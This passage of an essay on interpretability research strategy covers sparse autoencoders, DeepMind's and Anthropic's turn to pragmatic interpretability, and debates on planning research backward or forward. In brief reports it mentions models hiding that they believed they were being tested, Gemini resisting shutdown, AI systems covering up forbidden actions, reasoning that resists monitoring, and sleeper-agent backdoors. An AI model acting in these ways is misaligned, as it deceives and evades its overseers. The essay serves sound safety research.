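x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed direction that researchers hope stands for one concept, each f is zero or a positive number showing how strongly that concept is present, and b is a constant. A common version of the training minimizes

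|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ).

The first term is large when the copy x̂ is inaccurate. The second term keeps most of the f's at zero, so a person has only a few concepts to read. The setting λ determines how much accuracy to give up for a shorter list of concepts.

The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on this method and measured its progress by how accurate the copy was for a given number of active concepts. New designs improved the score, but the team could not say how useful the improvement was. As a hypothetical example, suppose a better autoencoder reduces the error from 20 to 15 percent. The remaining error might be noise, or it might include whatever an auditor most needs to see. Only a perfect copy would remove this doubt, and nobody expected to build one.

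The team learned more by testing the autoencoders on practical tasks. Contrary to its prediction, classifiers built from a few readable concepts mostly did not hold up better on unfamiliar data than ordinary ones. Autoencoders also did poorly at unlearning, which aims to remove particular knowledge from a model, and they did not beat the simple steering vectors in Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. But they were good for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as models' internal representations of whether they can recall facts about a given person or thing.

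Google DeepMind concluded that autoencoders are useful for discovery, but that researchers who already know what they want to study are better off building a dataset for it. It stopped prioritising the method. This is good evidence about autoencoders but weaker evidence about reverse-engineering in general. The choice of tasks also matters, because a classifier trained on labelled examples has an advantage when the labels already exist.

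In a companion post, Google DeepMind sets out the theories of change that it now finds most convincing:

- Science of misalignment. When a model does something harmful, researchers find out whether it was scheming or confused, and collect evidence strong enough to justify a serious response.
- Helping other areas of safety. This includes suppressing a model's awareness of tests and showing other researchers what their safety techniques changed inside a model.
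- Preventing the worst actions. Developers use a model that may be misaligned, but monitor it closely. Probes, which are small classifiers that read its activations, are cheap enough to run all the time.
- Helping to align models directly. Researchers use a model's internal computations to influence what it learns, for example by blocking an unwanted concept during training.

The team chose these partly because none of them requires a complete explanation. In its view, interpretability is good at finding the main causes of a behaviour but bad at finding all of them. Investigating one suspicious act requires only enough evidence about that act, which is much easier to get than proof that a model will never misbehave. The team's exploratory projects don't need a single firm theory of change, only at least one fairly plausible story of how they would help. This is close to what Nanda's comment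 had recommended.

Other researchers have taken up similar work. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on pragmatic interpretability.

### 2026: an audit, two objections and a second change of direction

Segerie argued in part that auditors do not need interpretability. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe an audit in which it helped. They train two copies of a language model together. One describes an activation in ordinary words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. During Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases where Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so, which an auditor reading only the model's output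 would miss.

Training rewards the two copies for rebuilding the activation accurately but doesn't directly require the description to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their audit findings with other methods. Like sparse autoencoders, the method is trained to reconstruct activations, but this time the researchers also tested whether it helped with an audit. They gave the tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and these agents did better than agents without it.

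*the pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) criticizes both this method and DeepMind's change of direction. It argues that researchers cannot pursue understanding and measured results side by side, because the results end up displacing the understanding. It says the language autoencoders' descriptions fail at both, because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a given statement, and the model writing the descriptions may invent the thoughts that an auditor wants to monitor. The risk of invented thoughts is a good reason not to rely on the descriptions alone. The general argument is less convincing, because some measured tasks test understanding. For example, researchers who claimed that a single direction in a model's activations controls refusal could predict that removing the direction would stop the model from refusing requests.

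Goodfire, an interpretability company, raised a different objection. DeepMind had listed superposition among the obstacles to reverse-engineering. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition, which came largely from an image model called InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in that model's last layer made sense on their own. In a version with ordinary design improvements but the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the last-layer neurons are easy to interpret. In a companion study of language models, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) find that people can describe neurons concisely and predict how they will respond.

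If this is right, the disappointing results of 2024 may have come more from the autoencoders than from the networks, and DeepMind may have given up too early. Cammarata presents the idea as a working hypothesis. Describing single neurons also falls well short of Greenblatt's standard, which requires explaining how the parts work together.

Three weeks after the Goodfire study, Anthropic announced a change much like DeepMind's. Its interpretability team had long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that over the past year the team has moved toward research that can help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and toward new ways of describing how models think. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, though the team does not consider them reliable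 enough to be a primary defence.

One of the reasons is that Segerie's advice to read what models write has become riskier to rely on. In 2023 he gave about a 60 percent chance that AI reasoning would stay mostly readable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Written reasoning can still be enough, as it was when DeepMind investigated Gemini's resistance to shutdown. The other main reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and someone has to find out why.

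### Which of the 2022 theories survived

Matching Nanda's list to the priorities of the two teams takes some judgement, but most of it is fairly clear.

| Theory in 2022 | Its place in the teams' later priorities |
|---|---|
| Helping other alignment research | Kept, and now central to both teams |
| Auditing, including for deception | Kept in a narrower form: finding evidence of particular problems, without certifying a model as safe |
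| Evidence about feared kinds of failure | Kept, as investigations of real misbehaviour |
| Using AIs to interpret AIs | Kept |
| Using interpretability in training | Kept, with modest hopes |
| Predicting future systems | Narrowed to anticipating how training will affect alignment |
| Microscope AI | Dropped |
| Trust between developers, norms and regulation | Dropped as aims of their own |

The four theories that the discussion group rated highest all survived, and none of the three it rated lowest did. This is weaker evidence of the group's good judgment than it appears, because Nanda both ran the group and led one of the teams.

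DeepMind's caution about training also supports Nanda's side of the 2022 disagreement with Shah. DeepMind accepts that enough training pressure will break any such method, and hopes only to nudge a model toward one solution over another that is about as easy to learn. Shah's objection to auditing is harder to dismiss, because both teams now spend much of their effort finding and explaining misbehaviour, which helps only if somebody acts on the findings.

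## Is it better to plan backward from the goal or forward from what can be studied now?

Segerie asked whether interpretability was the most direct route to each goal on Nanda's list. Richard Ngo replied that this is the wrong way to reason about novel research. He argued that nobody could have described the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and that Galileo would have struggled to name a practical benefit of astronomy. Ngo thought alignment researchers backchain too much from the end states they want and do too little forward-chaining to find questions that give useful feedback. He added that most machine-learning researchers have the opposite problem.

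Segerie answered that the same argument would shield any research topic from criticism. Ngo then proposed a test, which is to look for deep problems with fascinating phenomena, especially where researchers can get rapid feedback from reality. This test excludes some topics, but a problem can pass it and have nothing to do with safety. Ngo expects interpretability to help, arguing that people can only design safe networks if they understand what happens inside them, which is itself a short theory of change.

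Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind took a more modest position in the same discussion. He valued interpretability mainly for the new affordances it might produce, meaning new things researchers can do with a model that alignment methods could later build on. For example, a tool might automatically check which topics a model is thinking about. In a debate between two AIs, each could then criticize the other's internal reasoning as well as its stated argument. But Shah didn't backchain hard from such uses to current projects, because he found it very difficult to predict what affordances several more years of work would produce. He judged projects by whether they extended what interpretability could do. He had therefore become less excited about working out by hand how a model performs yet another algorithmic task, since these projects reuse the same techniques. He also liked practical tasks, because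 researchers who have misunderstood the model will fail at them.

Ngo went further in December 2025, in a reply to DeepMind's change of direction. He wrote, in what he called a provocative version of his claim, that it is nearly impossible to identify a theory of change in advance for the most important breakthroughs. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict, before inventing their theories, how those theories would change the world, and considering only plans that would work within ten years. Both examples are successes, so we can't learn from them how many equally curious people found nothing, or found something that made no difference.

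Shah replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. The two also disagreed about what such work achieves. Ngo wants research that might reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and thinks engineering fixes could easily do harm. Shah agrees that they could backfire, but expects them to reduce the risk substantially overall. A researcher who shares Ngo's doubt will distrust most theories of change for engineering work, even careful ones.

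### Too many routes to the goal

The 2018 LessWrong post on backchaining warned against using it for distant goals. Its first example was chess, where it would be absurd to decide at the start of a game to checkmate with a king and rook on the left-hand edge of the board and work back from there. Players build up general advantages first and plan for a particular ending later.

The author's other example was the Japanese navy in the Second World War. Japan had won its war with Russia after the naval battle of Tsushima in 1905, and its strategists expected one decisive battle to settle a war with the United States as well. They planned backward from that battle, down to the types of ship to build. Because their submarines were meant to wear down the American fleet beforehand, they neglected attacks on American shipping and protected their own shipping poorly. The United States had begun with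 similar ideas, but after its losses at Pearl Harbor it turned to capturing islands one after another, which did not depend on any particular battle.

One reader thought the Japanese had failed to imagine enough ways of losing, which can happen to people whether they plan backward or forward. The reader's counterexample was the Tet Offensive of 1968, a military defeat for North Vietnam that helped it win the war by demoralizing the American public. American planners who worked back from the ways South Vietnam could lose might have seen the danger, while planners who counted general advantages would have thought they were winning. Even in chess, players know which advantages matter partly because people have studied the endings. A king and two knights cannot force checkmate against a lone king, so an extra pair of knights can be worth less than it looks.

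Another reader offered what seems the best explanation of when backchaining fails, which is that the difficulty depends more on how many different states could immediately precede the goal than on how far away the goal is. Chess has an enormous number of checkmates, and each can arise from many earlier positions. Japan's goal, on this reader's account, was to stop Western powers from breaking up its empire. There were only about four ways to do that, few enough for a planner to think through one at a time: persuade them, deter them, beat their armies on land, or control the sea.

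In alignment, planning backward is probably easier near the goal than further down the chain. The first step back from the goal has only two options, which are to raise the chance that someone builds superintelligent AI safely or to lower the chance that someone builds it unsafely. A great many technical results might contribute to either, and nobody knows what most of them are.

Searching from both ends makes the problem smaller. Suppose there are b options at each step and d steps between the present and the goal. Someone who searches from one end only may have to examine bᵈ paths. Someone who searches from both ends until they meet in the middle examines about 2 × b^(d/2). With 10 options and 6 steps, that is

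10⁶ = 1,000,000 paths from one end, or 10³ + 10³ = 2,000 from both.

Researchers who plan in both directions work backward from the goal to list results that would be useful, and forward from what can be studied now to list results that look achievable. They then look for matches between the lists. Saving effort this way depends on describing the goal well enough to work backward from it and on recognizing a match, and both are less reliable in research than in searching a graph.

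Galileo's telescope, a favourite example of pure curiosity, fits this picture quite well. Bau (2025) tells the story in *In Defense of Curiosity*, a response to Nanda's case for pragmatic interpretability. Venetian craftsmen were already grinding fine glass into spectacles when news arrived of a Dutch spyglass. Galileo built his own, raised the magnification from three-fold to twenty-fold, and impressed the Venetian Senate by showing them ships fifty miles away. Then he pointed it at the sky, though he had no practical reason to. A reader objected that Galileo was hardly idle, since he had long been working on the great scientific questions of his time. Bau agreed and revised the text to explain that Galileo already found Copernicus's theory compelling. So Galileo had no plan for making anyone's life better, but he was guided by both an important question and a new instrument.

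### The case for starting from the goal

John Wentworth argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that most alignment researchers study easy problems, whether or not they are plausible bottlenecks to human survival. He compares these researchers to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where the light is.

Wentworth explains this partly by selection. In his example, Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when people can't check. She learns why it is hard, correctly concludes that she is making no progress, and moves to governance. Bob spends the same months on debate and gets small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. They can see that he is making progress, but it is very hard to measure whether that progress matters. Wentworth also thinks people instinctively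 avoid hard problems. Carol realizes that an AI might tamper with the sensors people use to check it, sees no way to start on that problem, and within seconds goes back to an easier one. His remedy is to recruit people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc, because in his experience they do see a way to start.

Wentworth assumes that most of the field works like this and refers readers elsewhere for the argument. Bob is also an awkward example, because Buhl and colleagues reached debate by working backward from a safe AI researcher, so backchaining can also lead to what Wentworth calls streetlighting. One reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* replied that much of this streetlighting is a correct preference for tractable problems. Another liked much of the essay but found its frame "implicitly backchainy", and thought people with good enough research taste can do great alignment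 work without directly trying to solve the problem.

Still, the story of Alice and Bob shows a weakness in Ngo's test. Researchers can learn from rapid feedback whether a project is making progress, but they can easily mistake that progress for evidence that the project matters.

Wei Dai, replying to Ngo's 2025 comment, agreed that open-ended curiosity often drives important science, but pointed out that it also drove most of the AI progress that created the danger. Dai would therefore hesitate to encourage more people to follow their curiosity, even within AI safety, because their work could turn out to be harmful. Ngo answered that early AI researchers were trying to understand thinking, but that the field put this aside when it began scaling up deep learning to improve measurable scores. He admitted that it is easy to fit such a theory to events afterwards. Even if Ngo is right about the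 history, understanding intelligence could help people build dangerous systems as well as safe ones.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team accepts that the most important insights might come from undirected exploration, and wants some researchers to pursue it. But the team expects that too many already do, because many researchers enjoy it most. This conflicts with Wentworth's view that the field drifts toward whatever is easy and fundable. Both are guesses about what attracts researchers, and neither is backed by a count of who is working on what.

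### Projects that run in both directions

Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, describes using both methods in the April 2024 interview *How I select alignment research projects* (Perez, Sleight and Balesni). Sometimes he picks a problem and looks for an approach. At other times he notices that a technique seems to work, pursues it, and thinks about its purpose during the project. For example, he might wonder whether a certain question would reveal if a model knows it is being tested, try it on a few models, and have an interesting result within hours. After about a day of experiments, he writes them up with a motivation and asks colleagues whether to continue.

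Many of his projects mix the two. His team chose to work on adversarial robustness (making models resist deliberate attempts to get around their safeguards) because it expected successful attacks to cause serious harm soon, but it chose among methods by seeing which worked. For the "sleeper agents" project, which found that safety training can fail to remove a model's hidden behaviour, his colleague Evan Hubinger spent about a week just thinking about what kind of failure the team should demonstrate, because experiments could not have answered that question.

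Perez thinks forward-chaining works best when a new generation of models has just come out and nobody has tried the obvious things. It also depends on working quickly, so he is wary of experiments that take more than a day, and more so of projects that need a month of preparation before the first experiment. He considers the approach underrated but warns that junior researchers will probably do less well with it unless a mentor can point them in a good direction.

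A commenter called Perez's approach a recipe for "very mediocre projects" that reliably lead to publications but that somebody else would have done anyway. Perez replied that his advice depends on whether alignment is shorter of ideas or of people to carry them out. He thinks some existing agendas are promising and get too little work, so a fast team could double the good work on one of them. His approach doesn't suit anyone who finds the existing agendas unpromising or thinks they already get more work than they deserve. Asking whether an agenda is promising and gets too little work is more useful than a general preference for planning backward or forward, because two researchers can ask it about the same agenda and see where they differ.

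DeepMind puts tighter limits on exploration. Its exploratory projects begin in a "robustly useful setting", one that looks valuable from several points of view and resembles future systems in important ways. The team excludes toy models and very small language models because their quirks may not carry over to larger ones. Researchers then follow their curiosity for a fixed period, stopping every few days to ask whether they have found anything. The team aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is working. At the end, researchers must show that their insight helps with a proxy task, which they may choose afterwards. If they can't find one, they can extend the project once, again with a time limit.

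Two weeks is very short for the kind of discovery Ngo has in mind. DeepMind admits that such limits might prevent breakthroughs, but says researchers can treat the deadline as a check-in and continue if they still have ideas. It also allows longer periods for inherently slow work, such as developing new model architectures.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic worked with even less structure in 2025, before it moved toward nearer-term safety work. According to DeepMind, the team would take an interesting question, such as what a model's "Assistant" persona is, and try whatever came to mind until they understood it. Lindsey found objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help during the research, and was wary of focusing on them too much. DeepMind considers the team unusually successful but doubts that many others could work with so few limits. DeepMind's main example of a good proxy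 task, the steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5, came from this team. The example therefore shows that a proxy task can reveal the value of a result, but it is much weaker evidence that researchers need to start from one.

### Evidence from funded research

Few studies have tested anything close to this question, and the two best-known ones reached different conclusions. In the 1960s, the US Department of Defense's Project Hindsight traced the research and development behind 20 weapons systems, mostly over the previous 20 years. Of the about 700 key events it identified, roughly 91 percent were advances in technology and 9 percent were advances in science. Only 0.3 percent of all the events came from science done with no practical need in mind.

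The National Science Foundation, which pays for basic research, then funded a study called TRACES (1968). It traced five innovations, including the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and the videotape recorder, over about 50 years. About 70 percent of the roughly 340 key events came from research with no particular application in mind. This research peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation, mostly too early for Project Hindsight to count.

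The answer depends heavily on how far back the investigators look. Both studies started from technologies that succeeded, so neither shows how often either kind of research fails. Each also reached a conclusion that suited its sponsor. If the pattern in TRACES holds for alignment, curiosity-driven work that starts now may produce useful results too late for anyone who expects transformative AI within ten years. But AI research moves much faster than the science behind the electron microscope did, so the delay might be far shorter.

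In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared 73 biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with 393 who had won early-career prizes but relied on ordinary government grants. The institute funds scientists for five years at a time, lets them change direction, and is forgiving at the first review, while the government grants usually pay for a specified project over a shorter period. The institute's scientists published an estimated 39 percent more papers and 96 percent more papers in the top 1 percent by citations, but they also produced more flops.

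This is some reason to worry about a two-week check. But the institute chose its scientists for their promise and gave them generous funding, and the statistical adjustments may not fully account for either. Citations are also a poor guide to whether work makes AI safer. The study compares patient with impatient funding, not backward with forward planning, and a researcher can backchain to a project that takes five years.

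### How well can anyone judge a proposal?

Both methods rely on somebody's judgement of which projects are promising. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well AI models share that judgement. Experienced researchers scored AI safety proposals, discussed their disagreements, and then revised their scores. The benchmark uses only the labels they gave with strong confidence, and consists of 92 pairs in which a model has to pick the proposal the experts preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60 percent of pairs, compared with an estimated 77 percent for human researchers. Guessing would score 50 percent, and with 92 pairs the margin of error on the model's score is about 10 points either way.

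Baig and colleagues measure agreement with researchers' preferences, so a high score would not show that a model can pick the research that makes AI safer, because the experts may share the same mistakes. Experienced researchers would still disagree with the label nearly a quarter of the time, even after discussion and on the pairs they felt surest about. One reader in the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE* estimated that the experts spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that the model had little room to reason and no web search.

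Studies outside AI safety find a similar weakness. *rTaste* (2026) gave AI agents a recent paper on language processing, with its code, and had them propose five cheap experiments and choose among them. It found no evidence that their choice was better than the first experiment they had written down. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals, based on the literature up to 2025, with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models chose much the same tasks and methods as the researchers but rarely proposed the same concrete approaches. In blinded reviews, experts rated the proposals that matched no human paper lowest, which suggests that the mismatch was not a sign of originality.

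AI agents can already do some alignment research once someone has specified the problem. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic described agents, built with Claude Opus 4.8, that each try to fix one known alignment failure. An agent searches the literature, proposes a method, trains a small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, tests the result on safety benchmarks, and tries again. Agents are not allowed to train the small model to imitate them or any stronger model, so any improvement has to come from the method. In this kind of work, researchers can tell from a benchmark whether a fix works, so they don't have to judge whether the agent's idea was good.

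Nobody has yet studied how this affects Perez's test, so what follows is inference. If agents can easily carry out well-specified projects, the ability to execute quickly becomes less scarce, which weakens his argument for joining an existing agenda. Choosing the problem and specifying it well become more valuable. Africa (2026) similarly argues in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that the main bottleneck is now turning vague concerns into precise questions and deciding which of them matter. But easier execution also makes forward-chaining easier. A researcher who once had time to try two speculative ideas in a month may be able to try fifty, and will then have to decide which results are worth following up.
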